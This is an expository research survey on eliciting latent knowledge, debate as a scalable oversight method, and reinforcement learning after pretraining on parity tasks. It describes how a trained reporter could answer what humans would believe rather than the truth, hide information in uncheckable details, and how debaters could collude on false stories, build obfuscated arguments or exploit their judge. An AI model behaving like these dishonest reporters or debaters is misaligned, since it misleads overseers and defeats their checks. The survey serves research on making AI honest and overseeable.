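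But training could also produce a more thorough simulator that checks for all 100 weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues point out that this simulator goes wrong on those weaknesses only when the predictor has missed them too, and then the translator also fails. The thorough simulator still misses attacks that rely on physics no human understands, and no human operator can label those attacks.

AI assistants could teach people to label harder cases. Each improvement rules out a simulator of the less informed person, but not a simulator of the better informed one. To close the gap completely, people would have to understand everything the predictor uses, which might take far more resources than training the predictor did. For example, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does.

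### When the simulator is simpler

If both reporters fit every label, the learner's prior determines which one it learns. A complexity penalty might favor the translator, because the simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a method of reasoning with it, while the translator only has to define a few human concepts in the predictor's terms.

The counterexample is a large or unfamiliar predictor. The simulator's length depends only on the human picture of the world, but the translator's length grows as the predictor's picture diverges from the human one. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three fixed rules. People in this world see only how many cells are on in each large block. They think in terms of objects, using a short table of each object's size and movement, whereas the predictor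 tracks every cell.

To determine whether an object is at a certain place, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object, while the simulator needs only the table and the counts. If there are five kinds of object, each an irregular pattern of a million cells, the translator must store about five million bits, but the table might fit in a few thousand. Comparing a million cells with a stored pattern also takes longer than checking a few block counts, so the simulator can be faster as well as shorter.

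Under a prior that halves a reporter's probability for each extra bit, a simulator that is 1,000 bits shorter starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one in its favour. Labels that fit both reporters don't change those odds. A simplicity prior therefore favours the wrong reporter whenever people's model of the world is coarse and the predictor's is detailed or unfamiliar to them. It favours the right one when the predictor already stores something close to the human concept in a few places, for example if a single artificial neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room.

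Pretraining could favor either the translator or the simulator. A predictor trained on human text may represent the world in roughly human terms, which shortens the translator. But it must also predict what people write, so it already contains a model of how people reason. A simulator that reuses this model is shorter too, because it doesn't have to include its own.

### Penalties on time and dependence

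A developer could penalise running time instead of length. The simulator must reason through the human picture of the world to answer a single question, while the translator can reuse results that the predictor has already computed. Even so, the translator may still be slower. If the predictor tracks 10¹³ quantities, a question about one diamond could depend on a large share of them, and the simulator's reasoning needs to be only as good as the training questions require.

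People could try to write questions that are slow to answer by simulation. For example, an operator might encrypt a message in front of the camera and then ask what it said. The simulator would have to break the code to answer. But the predictor might have to break it too, and then the translator couldn't answer either. A useful question has to be hard to answer from the video but easy to answer from the predictor's internal state. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a training set could be built from such questions, and they found this approach more promising than the complexity penalty.

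Another penalty applies to reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late. Suppose the predictor works through events in chronological order. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator also needs the predictor's results for the rest of the video, which might contain a clue such as a tear in the fake picture.

In the counterexample, a more careful thief first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter can therefore finish sooner by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. The penalty on late results favours this reporter over the translator.

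A translator also depends on the details of one predictor. If it tests whether the predictor's 38th and 187th quantities are equal, it will produce gibberish when attached to a predictor that uses those quantities for something else. The simulator reads only the video, so it works with many predictors. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters that work with many predictors. The justification is that a translator contains information about its predictor, so describing the two together can be shorter than describing each separately.

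Let T and S be the lengths of the translator and the simulator, and let c be the number of bits that the translator saves in describing the predictor. The joint description favours the translator when

c > T − S.

The saving c can't exceed the length of the predictor. In the Game of Life, the rules take a few lines and the translator takes millions of bits, so the saving is too small to favor the translator. A simulator can also avoid the penalty by comparing the predictor with a stored description and answering nonsense if they differ. A simple predictor takes few bits to store. Realistic predictors are longer because they must also describe the starting state of the world, including the people in it. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this helps, because a simulator provides just as much information about the people.

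### Looking for inconsistent answers

A simulator's answers to many questions might together expose it, even if each answer looks reasonable. Suppose that after a harmless-looking action, the predictor gives tampering a 49 percent chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1 percent chance. The diamond then looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. A person who doesn't understand the action gives each event a 1 percent chance, so when the diamond looks safe, they consider the two explanations equally likely.

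Across all the videos, the simulator on average reports each event with a probability of about 25 percent, but both together with a probability below 1 percent. If the events were independent, both would occur together about 6 percent of the time. The translator's answers don't contain this strange conflict between the two events, so a penalty on such patterns would favour the translator.

A more elaborate simulator could distort its answers to hide the pattern. It would need information about where human beliefs are wrong, but a model only twice as large as the human one might provide it. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, even this simulator could take less computation than a translator. Christiano and colleagues say their case against consistency checks is far from conclusive.

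Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which produced the original report, offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* group the proposals by the counterexamples that apply to them.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same | A simulator uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider |
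| Reward answers that another AI system finds useful | The translator's answers contain real information | A simulator hides information in details that nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | If a screen covers the camera a little faster each time, the simulator's answer flips once the camera misses the movement | A predictor stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that rightly reverses the answer |
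| Train a series of reporters alongside gradually improving predictors | Each new translator needs only a small update | A predictor acquires a second, unrelated way of predicting, and simulating a person is simpler than translating it |

The last proposal reflects a common hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest. Its counterexample applies even if the predictor changes gradually. The new way of predicting can have little influence on the predictions at first, but an honest reporter needs a whole new translator for it as soon as it appears. Adding a simulator instead may be simpler.

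These counterexamples are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible predictor on which it fails, because they want methods that work regardless of how a network works internally. Their examples therefore show that no penalty they tried is reliable in every case, but not how often each would fail in practice. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that some method works in every case.

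### How complicated a translator can be

Even a prior that favoured the translator would not help if finding or running the translator took too much computation. How much it takes depends on what counts as knowledge, and alignment researchers have distinguished three levels.

Under the most demanding definition of knowledge, the predictor knows everything that anyone could infer from its internal state with unlimited computation. If the predictor represents a row of dominoes, the reporter must work out how they will fall, even if the predictor never did. If it represents an encrypted file and enough information to determine the key, the reporter must break the code. No efficient reporter can meet this standard in general, and the standard requires much more than reporting what the predictor has worked out.

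At the middle level, the predictor knows a fact if a reasonably short and fast program could extract it from a record of the predictor's computation. A program that is K bits long and runs for T steps has a score of K + log₂ T, and the fact counts as known if the score is below some limit L. The program may decline to answer in some cases, but every answer it gives must be right, which excludes the trivial program that always answers "yes".

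A 1,000-bit program that runs for a billion steps has a score of about 1,030. Anyone who has the program can run it in seconds. Finding it by trying all programs in order of their score would take about 2¹⁰³⁰ steps, so this definition ensures that a translator runs quickly but not that it can be found quickly.

The least demanding level counts as knowledge only what the predictor also represents itself as knowing. This level may be enough to prevent deliberate deception, since a system that sets out to deceive must represent the true answer as one it could have given. It might also make the translator easier to find, but it is the vaguest of the three levels.

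These definitions bear on a disagreement about the worst case. If the translator can be arbitrarily complicated, any training process that limits the complexity of the reporters it considers will miss the translator for some predictors. Christiano answers that the translator may grow without limit as predictors grow, but perhaps not relative to the predictor. He counts the predictor as knowing a fact only if it uses the fact to predict better. The translator then has to handle only the structure the predictor uses, plus a fixed amount for the human concepts.

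If that is right, training the predictor and translator together shouldn't require far more data than training the predictor alone. For example, if each takes 1,000 bits to describe, the Occam bound is about 139,000 examples for the pair, compared with 70,000 for the predictor. That increase would be acceptable, but joint training could still return a simulator if the simulator were shorter than the translator.

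There are two objections to this narrow definition of knowledge. First, a predictor may store the positions of the diamond and the walls without ever computing whether the walls enclose the diamond. The reporter then has to do that calculation, and other questions may need much longer ones. Second, once a picture covers the camera, what happens behind it may no longer affect the video. The predictor then doesn't need to track the diamond, so by this definition it doesn't know where the diamond is, even though this is exactly the case the reporter is meant for.

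The first objection matters less if people need answers to only a few questions. A fixed list of answerable questions has some maximum difficulty, and the vault's owner mainly needs to know whether the diamond is there. The second objection is harder to avoid, but the reporter could still help by revealing that something is covering the camera, since the predictor does use that fact.

A short translator can also be slow. In the Game of Life, a translator could avoid storing millions of bits by storing the facts that pick out an object, such as "moves diagonally, one cell every four steps", and searching for a pattern of cells that fits them. But a million cells have 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, so the search would be impossible to carry out without some shortcut.

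### The impossibility theorem of 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows show what affects what and separate symbols mark the AI system's decisions and its reward. A variable is latent for the evaluators if they can't observe it, and the reward can't depend on it directly.

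Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer under the system's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on an assistant with 99 percent accuracy will occasionally make a wrong call that is still honest. They prove that for a sufficiently capable system with enough information to determine the answer, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers should then reward honesty, as long as the evaluators can recognise a correct answer.

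Suppose the evaluators are software engineers who label code as correct or faulty, and the system earns a reward when its verdict matches theirs. Friedl and colleagues show that if the engineers make mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will reproduce those mistakes and so be dishonest. Unpredictable mistakes don't have this effect.

Their main theorem concerns engineers who make no mistakes in training but would be fooled by some code outside it. In training, the same behaviour is best whether the goal rewards the correct verdict or the engineers' verdict. A system that pursues the second goal everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training but gives wrong answers on the code that would fool the engineers. If the training method does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training, it may return this one.

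Friedl and colleagues state in their abstract that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Their formal theorem is narrower because it assumes indifference, which they define as training being able to return either system, as far as the developers know. If developers could show that ordinary training favours honest systems, the theorem wouldn't apply to them, even if all their feedback concerned behaviour. The theorem also doesn't cover the penalties above, which deliberately favour some reporters over others. The case against those penalties rests on the counterexamples.

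Most of the other assumptions make the developers' task easier. The system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and the evaluators reason from a correct model of the world. The main result is stronger because it shows failure even under these favourable conditions. The theorem about predictable mistakes has tighter restrictions, including that the system's answers affect only its reward.

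The theorem contains no probabilities. A method would fail its standard by returning a dishonest system even once in a trillion runs. Developers could reasonably accept a high chance of honesty, and the theorem doesn't limit how high that chance can be.

One way to raise the chance of getting a translator is to train many reporters with different penalties and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. Christiano and colleagues recommend this as a practical measure, since a reporter that raises an alarm no human would have raised is probably not simulating a human. If each of ten reporters had an independent 30 percent chance of being a translator, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one was. Real reporters wouldn't be independent, because a predictor that is hard for one reporter to translate is hard for all of them.

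The theorem also allows for feedback based on a model's internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest that this feedback might come from interpretability research, which studies what a network's internal quantities represent. Interpretability would work well if one neuron tracked the diamond, although researchers would have to check that it didn't track people's beliefs about the diamond instead. If the concept is spread across the network in a complicated way, they must choose among many possible readings of it. Christiano and colleagues argue that this choice needs the same kinds of consistency checks and penalties as training a reporter.

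### Preferences and mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that simplicity also fails in the related problem of inferring what people want from what they do. Behaviour depends both on a person's preferences and on how well they act on them. Suppose a woman on a diet eats cake every evening. The natural explanation is that she wants to lose weight but gives in to temptation. But she might be perfectly rational and want exactly what she does. She might want the opposite and always choose the option she likes least, or she might have no preferences and simply follow a fixed rule. With suitable details, all four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation.

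A preference for short explanations doesn't favour the natural one. Each of the three odd explanations is a description of her behaviour plus a brief instruction, such as "she wants whatever she does". Any explanation that predicts her behaviour also describes it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description. The three odd explanations are therefore always close to the minimum length. The natural one has to specify both her goals and her weaknesses, and is probably longer.

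The same ambiguity affects reward models. When a reviewer picks a flattering answer, they may prefer flattery or may have misjudged the answer. A reward model that only predicts the choice doesn't have to separate these two explanations.

The vault is a more hopeful case than inferring what people want from their behaviour. The translator is sometimes the shorter reporter, so a simplicity prior sometimes helps. The two reporters also disagree about some videos, and anyone who can get into the vault and look for the diamond can find out which reporter was right. No observation of behaviour can distinguish between explanations that agree about everything a person would ever do, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing between them requires further assumptions about what people want.

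## Learning from a judge of debates

The penalties in the previous section are meant to change which reporter the learner prefers. *Debate* is meant to improve the feedback instead, and it leaves the learner's prior unchanged. A second AI system tries to show reviewers what is wrong with an AI system's answer before they judge it. In the vault example, it could point out the picture in front of the camera.

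*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. For example, asked where to go on holiday, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

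A verdict carries at most one bit, like the comparisons discussed earlier. Unlike an unaided reviewer's label, it reflects what the reviewer concludes after hearing the best arguments on both sides.

### Checking one step of a long calculation

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. The fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2⁵⁰ steps, far too many for the judge. In a debate, Alice states the total and the number of primes in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 100 splits a single number remains. The judge can quickly test whether that number is prime. If Alice's original total was right, Bob has no winning reply.

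If the debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one system's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because the results assume debaters with unlimited computation and nobody expects real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

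The judge also needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider calculations made of simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each operation, and Bob names one he says is wrong. If there are about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the one Bob named, and three for its two inputs and its output. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

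### Flaws that are too costly to find

Real debaters have limited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a version of debate in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. One debater writes out all its reasoning, such as a justification for every clause in a long contract. The other points to one step, and the judge rules on that step alone.

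The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the contract, but it can still be large. When people's judgments vary, the judge has to estimate how often they would accept the disputed step. With the constants in the published protocol, this takes about 20 million judgments even if the final result is no more sensitive than the individual judgments. The method also requires reasoning that a sufficiently patient person could check from beginning to end.

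Debaters can avoid writing everything out by arguing in outline and expanding only the disputed part, as in the prime-counting debate, but this can let a dishonest debater hide a flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that dishonest debaters could often build *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments that both sides knew contained an error but neither could find it. For example, suppose a fast test shows that a 617-digit number isn't prime, and a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none at or above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on such factoring being hard.

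Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim, and so on, until a human judges the last one. Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 90 percent. If Alice bets that one of these figures is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain is zero.

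*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suitable Bob exists for any dishonest Alice and needs only moderately more computation than her, as long as each claim splits into few parts. With ten parts, the bound on Bob's computation already contains a factor of about a billion. An honest Alice needs a *stable* argument, in which small errors in the probabilities of the parts cause only small errors in the conclusion. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it is fairly stable, because a few flawed studies don't change the conclusion. A proof that fails if any one of its many steps fails is much less stable, and the protocol may reject it even when it is correct. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability differently.

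### Learning what the judge accepts

All of these results are about checking answers. They show that the right answer wins if the debaters argue well enough, but not that training will produce debaters who argue that well. Most of them also assume that the debaters know how the judge decides.

An experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how much debaters may need to know about their judge. They trained a program to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time. The program then judged debates in which an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time. But before each move, the players tested 10,000 continuations on the judge, and no human judge could answer that many questions.

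*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn what the judge accepts. The judge follows a fixed rule that determines an answer from the question and both sides' arguments. The debaters know a class of possible rules but not which one the judge follows. In each round, they receive a question, and a *proposer* suggests yes or no. The proposer and a *responder* then exchange a fixed number of arguments and see the judge's verdict. The correct answer is the one the proposer can win with, however the responder replies, but nobody tells the debaters which answer that is.

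A verdict is weaker evidence than a label, because even a judge who follows the rule perfectly may return the wrong answer if the debaters choose poor arguments. The debaters can choose what to argue, much as a parity learner can choose its inputs. But they can't choose the questions, and they may never find out which of their past answers were wrong.

Lechner and colleagues count a mistake in each round where the proposer's answer is wrong. Their *debate learning dimension* is the most mistakes that any sequence of questions and verdicts can force on the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters, provided that some rule in the class fits all the verdicts. Formally, they draw a tree of the ways the rounds could go. Each branch is a choice of answer and arguments, and leads to a verdict and the next question. For each path through the tree, they find the rule that fits the verdicts and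 under which the proposer makes the most mistakes. The depth of the tree is the smallest number of these mistakes on any path, and the dimension is the greatest depth of any tree.

In one example, the same question comes up in every round, and there are 80 possible arguments. Either the answer is no and the judge always says no, or the answer is yes and exactly one argument, made by either side, convinces the judge of it. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they may need 40 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between answering yes and no, they make 20 mistakes in those rounds, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer. The dimension of this class is therefore 20, although a single correct label would reveal the answer.

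### Opponents and partners

The dimension describes debaters who share the goal of making few mistakes, but debate training normally makes them compete. Rewarding the responder only for winning isn't enough. If the proposer always has the right answer and a conclusive argument for it, every responder loses every round. All responders therefore do equally badly in the worst case, including one that never objects to anything. If the proposer instead starts with a wrong answer, that responder lets it pass, and the two may repeat the same debate forever.

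Lechner and colleagues instead score each debater by its *regret*, the number of losses it could have avoided if it had known the judge's rule. The total number of mistakes is then at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

Even with this scoring, opponents can fail where partners succeed. In a concrete version of one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, an assistant receives two kinds of question. The first kind asks whether it may send customers' addresses to couriers, and the judge always answers this correctly, whatever anyone argues. The second kind is a new question each time, and the correct answer is always no. To defend that answer, the proposer must cite the right one of two documents, and nothing indicates in advance which one it is. If the proposer cites the wrong document and the responder objects, the judge says yes.

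Partners can answer no to every new question and make at most one mistake, the first time the courier question comes up. They then learn the answer to that question from the verdict.

A competing proposer has to guess which document to cite, and loses half the debates on new questions if the responder always objects. Over 1,000 rounds, no strategy can guarantee fewer than 500 losses on average. A proposer that also guesses at random every time the courier question comes up still averages at most 500 losses, so it is optimal by this standard. But if the courier question comes up in every round, this proposer gives about 500 wrong answers.

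Lechner and colleagues prove that one proposer with the best possible worst-case regret fails to learn in such cases when the debaters compete. This is weaker than their claim that learning is impossible. Another proposer could remember the first courier verdict and do at least as well on every sequence of questions, though its worst-case regret would be no lower.

The example also doesn't show that developers should train debaters to cooperate. The partners in the model want to give correct answers, but a developer who sees only verdicts can't reward correctness directly. Irving and colleagues warned that two debaters who are both rewarded for acting honestly may collude on a consistent but false story. The dimension measures how much debaters who already want the right answer could learn from the verdicts.

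### The cost of wrong verdicts

Suppose up to 50 verdicts may be wrong in the example with 80 arguments. If the answer is yes, all 50 errors could fall on the one convincing argument, so the debaters can't rule out any argument until they have tried it 51 times. Trying all 80 arguments that often, two at a time, takes 2,040 rounds. If every verdict is no, debaters who alternate between yes and no make 1,020 mistakes in those rounds, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer.

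Lechner and colleagues prove that for every dimension d, there is a class of judges for which k wrong verdicts can force on the order of dk mistakes, even if the debaters randomise. For d = 20 and k = 50, dk is 1,000.

Ordinary online learners, who see a label after each guess, cope much better with errors. Their corresponding measure is the *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes that the worst sequence of examples can force when every label is correct. According to *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023), when this dimension is d and k labels are wrong, the best randomised learner makes k mistakes plus a term of order √(kd) + d. For the same values as before, d = 20 and k = 50, that is 50 + 32 + 20, or about 100 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. After a wrong label, an online learner gets more evidence about the answer from the next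 one, but a wrong verdict in a debate can lead the debaters to set aside the only argument that works, and they may then go through all the others before they try it again.

The debaters can always keep the average number of mistakes below 16dk, or 16,000 here. To do this, they run 200 copies (4k) of the strategy that works best with a judge who makes no errors, and answer by majority vote. In each round, one randomly chosen copy picks the arguments, and only that copy receives the verdict. Fifty wrong verdicts can therefore reach at most 50 of the 200 copies.

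Random errors can also be very damaging. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, every question has the same answer, and for each question one of the four possible pairs of arguments leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Debaters who argue at random get the right verdict three times in four, and they make fewer than nine mistakes on average before they settle on the answer. If the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, whatever the arguments, the verdict is right with probability ⅔ × ¾ = ½. It then contains no information, and the debaters can never do better than guess. If they instead received labels that were right two thirds of the time, they would soon learn the answer.

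Judges make many errors in practice. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85 to 90.40 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent, although that drop could be due to chance. Even a judge with 90.4 percent accuracy returns about 50 wrong verdicts in 520 debates.

Debaters may also learn to cause these errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a weaker AI judge supervising stronger debaters during training. Debate kept the judge's performance stable, but the debaters' accuracy levelled off below that of models trained on verified answers. The paper warns that debaters will still exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict what they can do. Errors that debaters seek out aren't random, so Lechner and colleagues' worst-case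 results are relevant to this training.

### Computation and the class of judges

The debate learning dimension measures how many mistakes the debaters make, but not how much computation they need. Suppose the judge always returns the correct label, which is the parity of ten features out of 100, and the debaters don't know which ten. They can answer by taking a majority vote of all 1.7 × 10¹³ candidate parities, and after each verdict discard the candidates it contradicts. Every mistake eliminates at least half the remaining candidates, so they make at most 43 mistakes, but the first vote alone requires evaluating every candidate. Gaussian elimination would avoid this work, but it is sensitive to wrong verdicts. The results on efficient honest debaters don't help here, because they assume that the debaters can already predict the judge's answers.

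The class of possible judges is also a prior. If it contained every possible rule, as in the oatmeal example, the learner could keep making mistakes on new questions forever. In practice, the knowledge needed to rule out most rules would have to come largely from pretraining. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on efficient honest debaters, expect pretrained models to predict how people would judge each step, so that developers need people only for the final check. If the judge's real rule is outside the class, every round where it differs from the closest rule in the class counts as a wrong verdict.

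The model also defines the correct answer by the judge's own rule. If a judge always rejects a true claim, however well the debaters argue for it, the rejection doesn't count as an error, and the debaters learn the judge's bias as if it were the intended goal. Irving and colleagues worry about this because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, which helps when the judges have different biases. If all the judges share a bias that no argument can overcome, the debaters learn a proxy goal.

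## Learning parity after pretraining on rare worked solutions

In debate, as in the earlier cases, the learner needs a good prior, and pretraining is the most likely source. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of what pretraining can contribute. Its task is parity, which is hard to learn because averages over the data contain almost no information about it.

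Each training example begins with d random bits. A fraction p of the examples then give a worked solution, which lists the running parity after each bit, and the rest give only the final answer. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the worked solution is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the final answer is 1. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict these sequences one symbol at a time.

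The parity covers all d bits. A small transformer can represent this function, so the only difficulty is learning it by gradient training.

### Why intermediate steps help

Each step of a worked solution combines the previous running parity with one new bit, so the model only has to learn parities of two bits, which are easy.

Worked steps help just as much when the learner doesn't know which bits matter. Suppose the answer is the parity of ten of 100 bits, and each example lists the running parity as the ten bits are added, always in the same order. The change at each step then equals one of the ten bits. A wrong bit matches that change in only about half of the examples, so after 20 examples the chance that any wrong bit still fits any step is below 0.1 percent. Finding the ten bits takes about 20,000 comparisons. A learner that sees only final answers and can query only averages over examples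 needs more than a billion queries.

*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) extends this to noisy data in which the order of the steps varies between examples. A simple correlation-based method finds k hidden features among d from about k·log(d/δ)/(1 − 2η)² examples, where η is the noise rate and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For ten features among 100, with 10 percent noise and 99 percent confidence, that is about 140 examples, ignoring constants. Without the steps, this is the noisy parity problem, which has no known efficient algorithm.

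The steps matter mainly as targets for training. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), models trained on written steps computed parities of 8 to 256 bits perfectly, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased the steps. Models trained only on final answers scored 66 percent on 8 bits and 50 percent on longer inputs. But 15 of 18 models that wrote no steps still learned a parity task when trained with the running parity as a target at every position.

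A model can also learn from written steps and later answer without them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity this way when training gradually removes the steps. The proof assumes that one of the network's components already outputs 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, which makes the task much easier. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a similar process in which each layer of the network takes over one level of the calculation.

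### What pretraining learns

On 50-bit inputs, Tsilivis and colleagues' models soon computed parities perfectly when p = 0.75, but were still at chance after more than ten million examples when p = 0.25. These results use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always outputs the symbol it assigns the highest probability. Across many values of p, greedy accuracy jumped from chance to nearly perfect at about p = 1/3.

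The models below this threshold had in fact learned to compute parity. When they instead chose symbols at random according to their own probabilities, they wrote worked solutions with probability p, as in the training data, and these were right. The other 1 − p of their outputs were bare answers, which they could only guess. Their accuracy was therefore

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2,

or 62.5 percent for p = 0.25. The guesses split evenly between right and wrong on every input. A majority vote over 101 sampled answers would therefore be right more than 99 percent of the time, without any further training.

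Greedy decoding hides this ability when worked solutions are rare. A worked solution starts with the first input bit, and a bare answer matches that bit half the time by chance, so the first input bit is always the more probable opening, with probability (1 + p)/2. After that bit, the model continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) and stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p). When p is below 1/3, stopping is more probable, so the greedy model copies the first input bit and stops, which is right half the time.

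On small problems, a model can eventually learn the parity from bare answers during pretraining too. This happened in some runs with 11 and 12 bits, but the number of examples needed seemed to grow exponentially with the number of bits.

### Doubling the odds

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to *reinforcement learning*, in which the model answers new questions and training makes rewarded answers more likely. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100 percent after a tiny fraction as many examples as pretraining used. The typical answer grew from one symbol to 50.

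The simplest of their algorithms, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), discards the model's wrong answers and trains it on the right ones. Nearly all the worked solutions survive this filter, but only half of the bare answers do. The share of worked solutions therefore rises from p to

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p),

which exactly doubles the odds of a worked solution, p/(1 − p). If p is 0.25, the odds go from 1:3 to 2:3. The share is then 0.4, already above the threshold of 1/3. If p is 0.05, it takes four rounds to pass the threshold.

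Two theorems confirm this account for a simpler model, a series of linear predictors that each produce one symbol. Each predictor's inputs include the products of the latest symbol with each input bit, so it can represent a single step of the parity computation but not the whole parity.

The first theorem covers pretraining for any p between 0 and 3/4. After a number of training steps polynomial in d, 1/p and 1/ε, the model writes a correct worked solution with probability within about ε of p, and a correct bare answer with probability within about ε of (1 − p)/2. Greedy decoding has chance accuracy when p is below 1/3 and perfect accuracy when p is above 1/3.

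The second theorem starts from such a model with p below 1/3 and applies STaR with a reward that checks every step of a worked solution. After on the order of log((1 − p)/p) rounds, greedy decoding gives a complete and correct worked solution for every input. The initial error ε must be at most a small multiple of the odds p/(1 − p), because the error can double in each round along with the odds.

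The bounds on training steps are polynomial, but for 50 bits and p = 0.25 they exceed 10¹⁸ steps even without the constant factors. Tsilivis and colleagues call them very pessimistic, and their transformers needed only millions of examples.

### Where the difficulty went

Reinforcement learning here makes the model use a method for parity that it already learned in pretraining, and teaches it almost nothing new about parity. Training only has to detect that worked solutions pass twice as often as bare answers, a difference that shows up in simple averages. The lower bounds on learning parity from bare answers still hold, but the model no longer has to learn that way, because whoever wrote the worked solutions supplied the method.

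Reinforcement learning succeeded only after pretraining on many worked solutions. With p = 0.1, it mostly succeeded after about five million pretraining examples, about 500,000 of which contained worked solutions. With p = 0.05, it was unreliable after the same number of examples, which included about 250,000 worked solutions, but did better after 640,000 worked solutions. The number of worked solutions may therefore matter more than the total number of examples.

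The logarithm in the second theorem makes it easy to underestimate how much data is needed when demonstrations are rare. If p is one in a million, 19 rounds are enough to pass the threshold. But the model initially writes only one worked solution in a million attempts, so collecting 1,000 of them in the first round takes a billion answers. Each later round takes half as many answers as the one before, for a total of about two billion. Pretraining would require even more data. If the model needed 500,000 worked solutions to learn the steps, they would be spread over 500 billion examples.

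If p is exponentially small, the method fails. With p = 2⁻⁵⁰, about 50 rounds would still be enough, but the model would need about 10¹⁵ attempts to produce its first worked solution. The limit also applies beyond parity. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case any such method needs exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the pretrained model.

### When the reward favours the wrong method

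*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies a more general version of the doubling. Its *task-advantage ratio* is the model's chance of passing the final check when it makes a given choice, divided by its chance when it doesn't. Training only on successful outputs multiplies the odds of the choice by this ratio, which is 1 ÷ ½ = 2 for worked solutions to parity. If the correct steps have a clear advantage throughout, the number of training rounds grows only with the square of the number of steps. Otherwise, training may take exponentially long or settle on wrong steps.

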